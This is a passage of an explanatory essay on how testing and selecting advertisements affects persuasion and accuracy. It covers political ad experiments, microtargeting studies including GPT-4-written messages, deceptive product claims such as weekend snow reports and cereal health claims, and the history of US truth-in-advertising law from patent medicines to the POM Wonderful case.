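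One reason may be that voters judge an ad against everything else they have recently heard. An ad about a candidate's experience might work well after an opponent attacks that experience, but have no effect in a year when voters don't care about it. Several features that predicted success in 2018 did not in 2020. These results don't prove the theories wrong about cause and effect, because campaigns chose which features to use. If producers only use testimonials when they have a good one, comparing ads with and without testimonials won't show the effect of adding one. But a campaign that used the 2018 patterns to choose its 2020 ads would have gained little, so it had good reason to test those ads.

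### Choosing the best of five ads

Suppose a Senate campaign in 2020 has $1 million for advertising and makes five ads instead of one. The table gives an average effect of 1.2 points and a spread *s* of 0.5. The campaign tests each ad on 2,000 people. Assume that their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after the analysis allows for party and other background. The chance error *e* is then 20/√2,000, or 0.45 points, and the earlier formula for best-of-*n* selection gives:

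expected gain = 1.16 × 0.25 / √(0.25 + 0.20) ≈ 0.43 points

On average, the winner is therefore about 36% more persuasive than an ad picked at random. According to figures the researchers got from people in the business, making an ad costs $15,000 and testing costs $2.50 per respondent. Four extra ads and 10,000 respondents would therefore cost $85,000, leaving $915,000 of a $1 million budget for airtime. If television advertising wins votes at $200 each, as the researchers assume from earlier work, an untested ad would win 5,000 votes and the winner of the test about 6,200.

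The researchers' own simulations, which use slightly more varied ads and optimize the test size, give a gain of about 1,600 votes for a $1 million campaign and about 15,200 for a $5 million campaign. The larger campaign gains nearly ten times as many votes with five times the money because it can afford better tests and then show the winning ad to more people. The researchers conclude that campaigns should spend 10–13% of their media budgets on testing, and that testing makes money matter more in elections.

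Real tests were often smaller than the one in this example. With 348 people per ad, the typical number for lower offices in 2020, the expected gain falls from 0.43 points to about 0.25.

These effects were also measured in a survey, where people watch an ad to the end and answer questions straight away. At home, they may look at their phones during the ad, forget it by election day or see the other side's reply. The researchers estimated that effects in real elections are about 100 times smaller. According to the errata, an average of 1.51 points in the survey corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field. At that rate, the winner's extra 0.43 points would come to roughly 43 votes for every million people the ad reaches.

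Dividing everything by 100 assumes that all ads lose the same proportion of their effect outside the survey. Campaigns make the same assumption when they choose ads this way. Nobody has tested it directly for political ads, because that would take huge field experiments comparing many ads. If viewers at home skip dull ads more often than funny ones, a dull ad that did best in the survey could do worse than a funny one on television. The evidence that rankings last over time is better. When the researchers reanalysed tests of policy ads that others had repeated after six months, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

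### Matching the ad to the person

Cambridge Analytica's idea was to show different people different ads, rather than find one good ad for everyone. This only helps if the ad that works best varies from person to person. Otherwise, a campaign should show everyone the same ad.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested personality targeting with Facebook ads for consumer products. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked things associated with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts. In their largest study, a British beauty retailer's ads reached 3.1 million women. The campaign had one set of ads for extraverts and another for introverts, and ran each set with both audiences. Women who saw the set that matched their presumed personality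 were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, an increase from about 10 to 15 purchases per 100,000 women.

Matching increased sales in that study but had no effect on clicks, so an advertiser who judged the ads only by click-through rate would have decided that personality targeting was useless.

In the second study, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app when its ad matched their openness to new experiences. Most of that difference came from people low in openness. In the third study, a message written for introverts got about 15% more installs of a puzzle game than the company's usual message. Everyone in that study belonged to the same, mostly introverted audience, so the new message might have worked better regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues offer some evidence against this.

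The main objection to these studies is that Facebook's software, not a random draw, decided who saw which ad. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised it in a 2018 letter. Braun and Schwartz (2024) later documented the problem in an experiment on an advertising platform. Even during a test, the platform's algorithm showed different ads to different mixes of users, in ways the advertiser couldn't detect. The extraverted ads might therefore have reached different kinds of women than the introverted ads did, even within the extraverted audience. In the crossword study, one ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926. These numbers show that delivery wasn't balanced, but they don't prove that the two groups differed in ways that affect installs.

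The same problem affects any campaign that uses a platform's testing tools to compare ads. An ad can win because the algorithm showed it to a more receptive audience, and it may do worse when the campaign shows it to everyone.

Survey experiments avoid this because the researchers assign the ads. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin, David Rand and others tested messages about two policies, then used the results to train a model to predict which message would work best on whom. They tested the model's choices on new people and compared them with showing everyone the single best message or picking messages at random. Targeting beat these simpler strategies by an average of 70% or more, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a different campaign situation. Rand told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works".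 Targeting on several attributes was no better than targeting on one, so a campaign could get the whole benefit by dividing people into a few groups.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new message for each person. The 8,587 American participants gave their age, party, religion and other details, then read about 200 words arguing for a position on one of four issues. Some messages used one to nine of the reader's real details, some used false ones, and some used none. A control group read nothing.

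| Message | Average effect on support (points) |
|---|---|
| Matched to the reader | 4.83 |
| Not targeted | 6.20 |
| Matched to false attributes | 3.12 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, matched messages did significantly worse than untargeted ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't help either.

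Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups poorly. They cite evidence that RLHF can push a model towards attributing a single typical opinion to everyone in a group, such as Democrats, which would make its messages sound stereotyped. This could also explain why Tappin's team got a better result, since its model was trained on how people had responded to each message, while GPT-4 had to infer from a list of attributes.

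GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that the experiment doesn't show personalization is ineffective, and they expect others to find an advantage. So far the results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear benefit from customizing them. That was also true when people could interact with the AI, though the experiment left many ways a chatbot can personalize a conversation untested.

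*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a consistent advantage for ads that matched people's personalities, and estimates that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000. But participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed, and the estimate counts anyone whose rating crosses the middle of a five-point scale as persuaded. This measure is closer to approval of an ad than to a changed opinion, let alone a changed vote. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a pop-up warning about targeted ads and found that matched ads kept their advantage over unmatched ones.

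### Experiments on whole campaigns

Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* summarizes 49 field experiments, which measure how campaigns affect people in their ordinary lives. The experiments mostly tested door-to-door canvassing, mail and similar contact. In general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, the paper's best estimate of the direct effect on people's choice of candidate is "essentially zero". Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months earlier, but the effect had faded by election day. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

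An estimate near zero is consistent with the Swayable results. If an ad shifts 0.015% of the vote, an ordinary field experiment can't detect it, but a campaign that advertises to millions can still gain some votes. Kalla and Broockman warned in Good Authority that they had the least evidence about television ads. Their experiments measured the effect of adding contact to an existing campaign, and a candidate who stopped campaigning altogether might lose far more votes than the added contact gained.

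Some of the clearest successes of targeting came from Working America, an organization connected to the AFL-CIO union federation. It ran early experiments to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters and avoided the ones who reacted badly. Compared with targeting based on polls and intuition, this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state and an extra 9.3 in a Senate race in another. As in Tappin's study, the gain came from measuring responses and didn't require personality profiles.

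*The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on an $8.9 million campaign against Trump in 2020, in answer to the common complaint that field experiments test too little advertising to matter. The left-leaning group Acronym chose 2 million seemingly persuadable voters in five battleground states and withheld its ads from a random subset. It delivered an average of 754 ads to each of the others over eight months.

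On average, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout (an estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues think these results make the popular story about Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 implausible, at least the idea that the ads swung the election by changing turnout.

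However, the researchers couldn't observe how people voted. At $200 per vote, $8.9 million would buy 44,500 votes, or about two for every 100 people in the experiment. Turnout records can't show whether that happened, because someone who switches from Trump to Biden still counts as one voter.

The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues instead removed ads. In a study of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, they hid political ads from a random part of each group for the six weeks before the 2020 election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarization or donations. Most presidential ads on the two platforms had gone to the parties' own supporters, and the most common type asked for money. Much of this advertising was therefore closer to the fundraising emails described earlier than to an attempt to change minds. Participants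 could still see political ads elsewhere, and Kalla and Broockman would expect persuasion to be weakest that close to an election.

### Are the winning ads less truthful?

None of these experiments compared the truthfulness of winning and losing ads. The assistants who coded Swayable's videos recorded whether an ad presented facts and whether it cited a source for them, but they didn't check the facts. Ads that cited a source were not consistently more or less persuasive than ads that didn't, so the archive gives no sign that testing favors either kind.

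Fact-checkers' published verdicts aren't enough to compare the accuracy of winning ads with that of the ads they beat in testing. Fact-checkers usually choose claims that look doubtful, so the share they rate false doesn't measure how accurate the average ad is, and they rarely know which versions an ad beat. As with Upworthy's headlines, a proper comparison would require people to rate the accuracy of every ad in a batch without knowing which ones won.

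Even the Swayable archive might be too small for this. In the example with 348 people per ad, noise would make a true correlation of −0.2 between accuracy and persuasiveness look like about −0.08. Reliably detecting a correlation that weak takes around 1,100 ads, nearly twice as many as the archive contains. But noise also reduces how much accuracy is lost by selecting ads this way. If the true correlation were −0.2, choosing the ad that tested best out of five, with tests of that size, would lower average accuracy by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

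Neither positive nor negative ads had a consistent advantage in the Swayable archive, so choosing ads by their test results probably wouldn't have made them much more or less accurate by changing their tone. If a test did favor attacks, it might lead to more documentation. The political scientist John Geer argues in his book *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) that attack ads are better than their reputation. He studied presidential campaign ads from 1960 onwards and found that attacks were more specific than positive ads and more often came with evidence. Viewers want some reason to believe an accusation, whereas a candidate can promise a brighter future without proving anything. Even if Geer is right, an ad can cite a real vote in Congress and still misdescribe the bill.

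A campaign can still write a false ad and find that it tests best, and US law allows most false political speech. Cost has partly limited this selection so far, since most campaigns can't afford to make many versions of a video at $15,000 each. AI is removing that limit, and campaigns ran AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections.

If an AI-generated ad cost $100 to make and were as good as a filmed one, the campaign in the earlier example could test 16 ads instead of five for about the same money, still with 2,000 respondents each. Its expected gain would rise from 0.43 to 0.66 points. Almost all of the money would then be spent on respondents, so further savings on production would make little difference.

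Cheap production may matter more for accuracy because campaigns can now test fabricated speeches. Some of the 2026 ads only used AI in place of stock footage, but Fortune described one with a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. With only real recordings, a campaign could quote an opponent out of context but couldn't test multiple invented speeches.

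## When product advertisements mislead: claims buyers can and cannot check

A campaign that wins votes with a false ad keeps those votes, but most companies need repeat customers. Whether a false product claim is profitable therefore depends on if and when buyers find out.

Economists sort a product's qualities by how buyers can check them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover by using the product. The color of a shirt is a search quality and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which ordinary buyers can't judge even afterwards, such as whether a car needed the repair a mechanic sold them. Nelson applied his distinction to advertising in 1974. Sellers gain little by lying about search qualities, so false claims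 should be most common where checking is slow or impossible.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a company makes $2 profit on each jar of sauce. An honest ad persuades 1,000 people to try it, and each buys five jars in total, for a profit of $10,000. A false ad persuades 1,200 people. A share *q* of them find out and never buy a second jar, while the others buy five:

profit from the false ad = 1,200 × $2 × (5 − 4q)

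The company makes $12,000 if nobody finds out and $2,400 if everyone does. The false ad pays as long as fewer than about 21% of buyers discover the truth. If customers would buy only one jar anyway, as tourists might, it pays no matter how many find out, because the company makes $2,400 instead of $2,000. The example leaves out fines and customers who warn each other.

An A/B test that counts first purchases would show the false ad ahead by 20% in all of these cases, including the one where the ad cuts the company's profit by three quarters.

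### Fresh snow at the weekend

Skiers can see how much new snow a resort has only after driving there, which makes new snow an experience quality. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected 56,402 daily snow reports from 437 North American resorts over four seasons, starting in 2004–05. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow a day. A US government model estimated 1.22 inches for the resorts' locations, and nearby weather stations at similar elevations recorded 1.08.

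That gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, since developers put resorts where a lot of snow falls and the model may miss very local differences. Zinman and Zitzewitz therefore compared each resort with itself on different days. Snowfall doesn't follow the working week, but the incentive to exaggerate does. Many weekday skiers have already booked a vacation, while weekend skiers are freer to choose a resort by its snow report. The researchers estimated this equation:

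reported snow = β × weekend + week effect + resort effect + error

The week effect accounts for snowy and dry weeks, and the resort effect for permanent advantages such as altitude. β is then the extra snow that resorts report on weekends, which was 0.24 inches, or about 22% more than on weekdays (p = 0.04). In the government model, the weekend difference was 0.07 inches, which could easily be chance.

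Adjusting for measured snowfall shrinks the effect to between 0.17 and 0.18 inches using the government model, and to between 0.11 and 0.15 inches using weather stations, according to the *Online Appendix for "Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?"*. Some of these estimates are only borderline significant. The effect also varies widely between resorts. Most seem to report honestly, while perhaps 10–15% add half an inch or more at weekends. The effect was larger at resorts with expert slopes, whose customers care most about fresh snow, and at resorts that didn't offer a money-back guarantee.

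Resorts may have been able to mislead skiers without inventing any numbers. Staff measure the snow, at some resorts at several points on the mountain, and pass the figures to marketing. Marketing could publish the mid-mountain figure during the week and the summit figure on Saturday, which would be best-of-*n* selection among true measurements. Zinman and Zitzewitz couldn't tell whether resorts did this, but they did find signs that resorts were more likely to round a trace of snow up to a full inch at weekends.

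It isn't clear that resorts profited from exaggerating snowfall. An earlier version of the study, *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2012), looked at visits to resorts' websites by people living within 150 miles. Visits rose by 61% for each extra inch a resort reported, but at weekends they responded only to the government's figures. Skiers apparently knew to distrust resorts' weekend reports. The published article omits this analysis, and website visits don't measure ticket sales.

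On January 8, 2009, SkiReport.com added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post conditions from the chairlift. Their posts appeared below the resort's official report. People still at home could then check the conditions before going, which turned an experience quality (one that buyers can judge only after buying) into a search quality (one that they can check beforehand).

Zinman and Zitzewitz compared resorts with and without good iPhone reception. After the launch, the weekend excess fell by 0.22 to 0.27 inches more at resorts with reception (0.17 to 0.24 in the published appendix). Either range is about as large as the original weekend effect. But they call this result "merely suggestive", because the two groups of resorts may have differed in other ways and slopeside webcams may have spread at the same time. They also had less than one season of reports after the launch.

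So some sellers exaggerate even when customers can check a claim within hours. A skier who finds bare ground has already made the drive and, before the app, had no quick way to warn other skiers.

### Health claims

Parents can't tell whether a breakfast cereal has made their child more attentive. From January 2008, Kellogg's advertised its Frosted Mini-Wheats as "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". In April 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, made the company stop.

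In *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, Rao and Wang (2015) used this order and three others to estimate how much false health claims increase sales. They tracked purchases by a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 households, adjusting for prices, advertising and competing brands.

| Product | Claim | Fall in monthly revenue four months after the order | As a share of average monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
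| Frosted Mini-Wheats | Makes children more attentive | $3.51 million | 28% |
| Activia yogurt | Relieves irregularity | $3.82 million | 12% |
| DanActive yogurt drink | Helps people avoid colds and flu | $0.40 million | 16% |
| Airborne supplement | Fights off colds | $3.63 million | 67% |

The companies replaced the false ads with others, so a lack of advertising doesn't explain the falls. But the orders also made national news, and some shoppers may have stopped buying the products because they were angry at being misled, so the falls probably overstate what the claims had been earning. The Activia result is the least convincing, because its competitor Yoplait lost even more market share. Rao and Wang suggest the bad publicity also hurt Yoplait, but something else may have hurt both brands.

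Households that first bought Mini-Wheats after the attentiveness claim appeared were the quickest to stop buying it after the order, while loyal customers mostly kept buying it. This fits the sauce example, in which the lie attracts new customers but existing customers stay because of the product.

Rao and Wang calculate that the claim brought Kellogg's $105 million in extra revenue over 32 months, compared with a $4 million fund to settle a class-action lawsuit. Their figure is for revenue, not profit, and they assume that the claim caused the whole rise in market share. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, the settlement would have equaled only about 15% of it.

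These four cases can't show how common false claims are, because Rao and Wang started from a list of companies the FTC had already pursued. For *Content analysis of false and misleading claims in television advertising* (2014), Faerber and Kreling instead took a random sample of drug ads from US evening news broadcasts and compared each ad's main claim with the evidence. Half of the 168 ads were for prescription drugs and half for over-the-counter drugs, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

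Scientific American reports that only about a third of the ads made objectively true claims. More than half were potentially misleading, meaning they exaggerated, left out something important, offered opinion as fact or made unreasonable links to a better lifestyle. This definition is broad, and a narrower one would give a lower rate.

Scientific American's *Study Finds Most Drug Commercials Misleading* reports that 60% of prescription drug ads and 80% of over-the-counter drug ads were false or misleading. A doctor has to approve a prescription, so an expert is involved before the sale. Faerber became interested in the subject when the allergy drug Claritin moved from prescription to over-the-counter sale and its commercials suddenly made "six times more claims" for its benefits. However, prescription ads also face different rules, so the doctor's role may not explain the gap.

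Ads aimed at doctors can mislead too. The review *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* describes a series of Australian studies that judged 31% of ads misleading in 1986 and 1987, 16% in 1989 and 8% in 1994. A study of several countries found relatively few misleading ads in most countries, but 25% in Brazil, 30% in Italy, 38% in Pakistan and 50% in Finland. That study didn't define "misleading" and used a different evaluator in each country. These figures are too inconsistent to show whether experts are harder to fool. None of this research tests Nelson's idea directly by comparing drug claims with claims about search qualities.

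Some sellers also fake the sources buyers use to check claims, so a careful buyer looking for an independent review could find one the seller wrote. The FTC shut down 150 websites on which ten companies, mostly selling weight-loss products and other supplements, had presented their advertising as independent news. Anita Rao found that such sites changed readers' beliefs about the products and got some of them to spend money, according to Chicago Booth's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In*.

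### Why companies rarely measure the long-run effect

Companies struggle to measure even the immediate effect of an ad on sales. If they knew how each ad affected their profits over several years, they could drop the false ones that drove customers away. In 2015 the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large online advertising experiments and found that the typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. This is mainly because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation of individual spending is often ten times the average. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 630,000 people in each group to reliably detect a 5% rise in sales.

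Advertising also has small effects on average. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 consumer brands and estimated in 2021 that doubling television advertising would raise the median brand's sales by only about 1%. Repeat purchases take months, so companies have good reason to judge ads by clicks or first purchases, which they can count before most buyers have checked the ads' claims.

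When companies compare ads using an advertising platform's own tests, each version reaches a different mix of people. Marketing researchers call this problem divergent delivery, and it also affected the personality-targeting studies. It happens because the platform holds an auction whenever a user is about to see an ad, even during a test. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to respond to each ad.

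Braun and Schwartz tested job ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook in 2018. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence unit, which pictured mostly women, but 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer. The difference is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics Facebook reports to advertisers, and its algorithm uses many others.

Divergent delivery can even make the worse ad win. Braun and Schwartz give an invented example with two kinds of user, poets and quants, and two ads, one built on words and one on numbers.

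| Ad | Effect on poets | Effect on quants | Share of viewers who are quants | Average effect in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad gets a better overall response because the platform shows it mostly to quants, who respond more to either ad. An exaggerated ad could beat a more persuasive honest one in the same way if the platform showed it mainly to the most eager buyers.

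Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, Facebook's parent company, so the team could use data that outsiders can't see. They compared the groups in each test on 86 user characteristics. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences between groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests that randomly withheld an ad from some users, only 0.16% did.

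In many of those A/B tests, advertisers deliberately gave each ad a different audience or budget. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with matching settings, the figure was still 14.4% for ads meant to produce purchases or similar actions, but 5.1% for ads meant only to raise awareness. They found little or no imbalance under much stricter settings, which only 20 of the advertisers' tests used.

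Burtch and colleagues say divergent delivery is intentional, because advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with the platform's usual targeting. That is reasonable for a company choosing its next Facebook ad, but it means researchers can't use ordinary platform tests to find out whether people respond more to accurate or inaccurate ads.

### What this predicts for accuracy

In the earlier formula, whether selection raises or lowers accuracy depends on the sign of *r*, the correlation between response and accuracy among the variants. The economics of checking suggests which sign to expect for each kind of claim.

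| Quality | *r* if the test counts first purchases | *r* if it counts repeat purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Near zero or positive | Near zero or positive |
| Experience | Negative, unless other buyers' reports arrive first | Positive |
| Credence | Negative | Negative |

The negative signs depend on two assumptions, that buyers who can't check a claim respond to how impressive it is and that more impressive claims are more often false. Kellogg's could have claimed a 5% improvement in attentiveness or a 50% one, and parents could not have told which was closer to the truth.

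Nobody seems to have measured *r* for product ads directly. The evidence is strongest for credence claims, where Rao and Wang found large falls in sales after false claims ended, though they didn't compare false claims with true ones. For experience qualities, the ski reports suggest that faster checking reduces exaggeration, but the result from the phone app is tentative.

The same reasoning applies to headlines and fundraising emails. Readers can check a headline only after they click, so choosing headlines by subscription renewals would be more likely to favor accurate ones than choosing them by clicks. Donors who respond to a promise of matching funds usually never learn whether anyone matched their money, so choosing emails by repeat donations wouldn't favor honest promises.

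## Truth-in-advertising law, from patent medicines to proof before claims

Buyers can never check a credence claim, so a seller who lies in one doesn't lose repeat business. Outside rules therefore matter most for these claims. Around 1900 the worst of them in the United States were for medicines, and much of the country's advertising law grew out of attempts to control such claims. Each attempt left sellers a loophole. Until 1972, regulators had no general rule that let them act against a claim without proving it false.

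### Cures that sold without working

Patent medicines were remedies that companies sold directly to the public, mostly with secret formulas. Many contained alcohol, opium or cocaine. In *The Great American Fraud*, a series for Collier's Weekly, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on patent medicines that year.

Most sick people recover whatever they take, so even a useless remedy had grateful customers. Adams pointed out that testimonials came from these people and not from those who died. If 90 of every 100 buyers would have recovered anyway, a company could easily print ten sincere letters, and readers would learn nothing from them about whether the medicine worked.

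Warning people did little good. One Chicago drugstore called patent medicines worthless in a window sign, and its staff told customers the same, but the medicines still made up a third of its business. Newspapers had a reason not to warn their readers. F. J. Cheney, who sold a catarrh cure, put a clause in his advertising contracts that cancelled them if a law that hurt his business passed. When an Illinois legislator proposed one, Cheney reminded about forty papers of the clause. By his account, every one of them ran an article the next week, and the proposal went no further.

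### From labels to advertisements

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it a crime to ship a drug across state lines if its label was "false or misleading in any particular". Labels also had to disclose ingredients such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine.

Five years later the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sold "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", allegedly knowing it was worthless. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that Congress had banned only false statements about what was in the bottle. He thought Congress probably had not wanted officials to settle medical questions on which opinions differed widely. Charles Evans Hughes, one of three dissenters, answered that some cures are worthless by anyone's standard. He listed sellers who had already pleaded guilty under the same law to making false claims.

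In 1912 Congress extended the act to claims about curing disease, but only if they were "false and fraudulent". The U.S. Supreme Court held that this required prosecutors to prove intent to deceive, so someone who sincerely believed in a useless cure could keep selling it. The act also covered only packages and labels, which left sellers free to make the same claims in newspapers.

The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, could act against newspaper ads, but its statute banned only "unfair methods of competition". The FTC tried to use this ban against the seller of Marmola, a weight-loss remedy made of dried thyroid gland and laxatives, for calling the product safe and scientific. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Marmola was unsafe without a doctor's supervision, but ruled against the FTC because it hadn't shown that the ads took business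 from any competitor.

The FTC sued Marmola's seller again in 1935, this time with evidence about rival products, and won in 1942. By then Congress had passed the Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938, which also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and let the FTC act on harm to consumers without proving harm to competitors.

### Evidence before the claim

The FTC still had to prove that claims were false, which could take longer than the advertising campaign. The makers of Geritol, for example, advertised the tonic as a cure for fatigue. They continued after a final order to stop, and the dispute lasted fifteen years before a court imposed fines of more than $800,000, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 article in the Duke Law Journal.

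The rule changed with Pfizer's sunburn product, Un-Burn. In its television ads, a model in a bikini said that it "anesthetizes nerves". Before running the ads, Pfizer had tested on people whether the product was safe, but not whether it relieved pain. It had injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs, which reveals little about the effect of rubbing a product on human skin.

In July 1972 the FTC ruled that making a factual claim without a "reasonable basis" is illegal even if the claim turns out to be true. Otherwise, it argued, buyers would have to find out for themselves whether a product worked, and honest competitors could lose customers to companies that had merely guessed. Under this requirement, called substantiation, the advertiser must have the evidence before the ad runs, so the audience doesn't need to detect a falsehood and the FTC doesn't need to prove one. Cas Hobbs, a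 lawyer who helped draft the decision, described this as a major and lasting shift in the burden of proof.

The requirement to have evidence before making a claim gives companies a legal reason to reject false claims before testing them on anyone, as a careful editor might with headlines. An A/B test can't supply that evidence because it measures how people respond to a claim, not whether the claim is true.

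The Duke article objected that Congress had apparently expected cases to depend on whether a claim was true, not on how much research the company had done. When Congress debated what became the Wheeler-Lea Act, its sponsor, Senator Burton Wheeler, said that a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world could say so. The article also complained that advertisers couldn't predict how much evidence would be enough, because the FTC weighed several factors case by case.

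### What an ad claims and how much proof it needs

Before anyone can judge the evidence for an ad, they have to decide what the ad claims. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they buy. The FTC doesn't have to show that the ad actually misled anybody. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or people who are dying, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the ad.

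The FTC judges an ad by the overall impression it gives. Accurate text may not excuse a false headline, because people may read only the headline. Upworthy's tests did not account for those readers.

In the letter, the FTC also said it would be slower to bring cases about cheap, frequently purchased products that people can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. But a judge's initial decision published by the FTC (1981) found that people can't judge painkillers objectively, partly because of the placebo effect and partly because advertising has shaped what they expect to feel.

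In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) listed six factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs:

1. the type of claim
2. the product
3. the consequences if the claim is false
4. the benefits if it is true
5. the cost of getting evidence
6. the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The third and fourth factors pull against each other. Suppose the existing evidence gives a claim a probability *q* of being true. Publishing it brings buyers a benefit *B* if it is true and a harm *H* if it is false. It does more good than harm on average if:

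q > H / (B + H)

If a false claim would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, as might happen with a cancer cure that keeps people away from surgeons, the claim should be more than 90% likely to be true. If the harm would be a quarter of the benefit, 20% is enough. The FTC doesn't calculate anything like this, but the arithmetic shows why one standard of proof for every product would be a mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* uses breakfast cereals to argue against demanding too much proof. It argues that health information in cereal ads could do little harm if it was wrong, and that it taught the public a lot about nutrition once competitors joined in.

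Companies can raise the standard of evidence they have to meet by what they say in an ad. If the ad says "tests prove" or "doctors recommend," the company must have those tests or recommendations before the ad runs. Evidence found later doesn't make the original ad legal, though the FTC may decide not to sue if it shows that the claim was true.

### Pomegranate juice in court

POM Wonderful sold pomegranate juice and supplements, and by 2010 its owners and their companies had spent more than $35 million on over 100 studies of pomegranates. POM's ads used some of these studies to suggest that the products could treat or prevent serious diseases. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Sri Srinivasan (2015) compared what the company advertised with what it left out.

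| Condition | Result in the ads | What the ads left out |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Up to 30% less thickening of the artery wall among ten patients who drank the juice for a year | Two larger placebo-controlled trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference |
| Prostate cancer | A marker of tumor growth took 54 months to double instead of 15, among 46 patients | There was no control group, and the patients' earlier surgery or radiation often has the same effect |
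| Erectile dysfunction | 47% of men reported improvement with the juice and 32% with a placebo (p = 0.058) | A scientifically validated questionnaire found no significant difference (p = 0.72) |

The larger heart trials finished in 2005 and 2006. In 2008 and 2009 the company still spent $1 million on a campaign that included the 30% figure.

Every number in the table was real, but the company misled people by choosing which results to publicize, much as Adams's medicine sellers had chosen which letters to print. This is best-of-*n* selection applied to evidence. If a product does nothing, a well-run trial has a 2.5% chance of producing a statistically significant result in its favor at the conventional threshold. A company that runs ten such trials has a 22% chance of getting at least one favorable result, and about a 2.5% chance of getting two or more.

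In 2013 the FTC ruled against the company and ordered it to have at least two randomized controlled trials before claiming that a product treats or prevents any disease. The appeals court upheld the ruling and agreed that one trial was a reasonable minimum, but it rejected a blanket requirement for two. Srinivasan argued that a single large, very well-designed trial might convince every expert, and that consumers would then go without useful, true information while the company ran another.

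The ten-trial example shows what the second trial would have added. But the order also requires a company to weigh its favorable trial with all the other relevant evidence. That guards against citing only the successful trials, provided the failed ones become known. POM initially delayed publication of the largest heart trial, which came out in 2009.

Some of the company's ads called its results "promising" or "preliminary". The FTC found that these words didn't correct the overall impression and that "promising" made the studies sound better. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have been enough. The court answered the complaint that trials cost too much by saying that the company could always make a weaker claim.

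### Boasts, implications and politics

Advertisers need evidence only for objective claims. The law allows puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became misleading beside ads comparing the company's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that this affected what people bought. It isn't always obvious which claims are puffery. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC decided that people would take the phrase, alongside the company's other claims, as evidence that the antenna was better than others.

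Literally true statements get less protection than boasts. The FTC's decision *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984) banned the name "Aspercreme" for a cream without a significant amount of aspirin. But such cases take more work, because the FTC has to establish what an ad implies by asking whether at least "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would take it that way.

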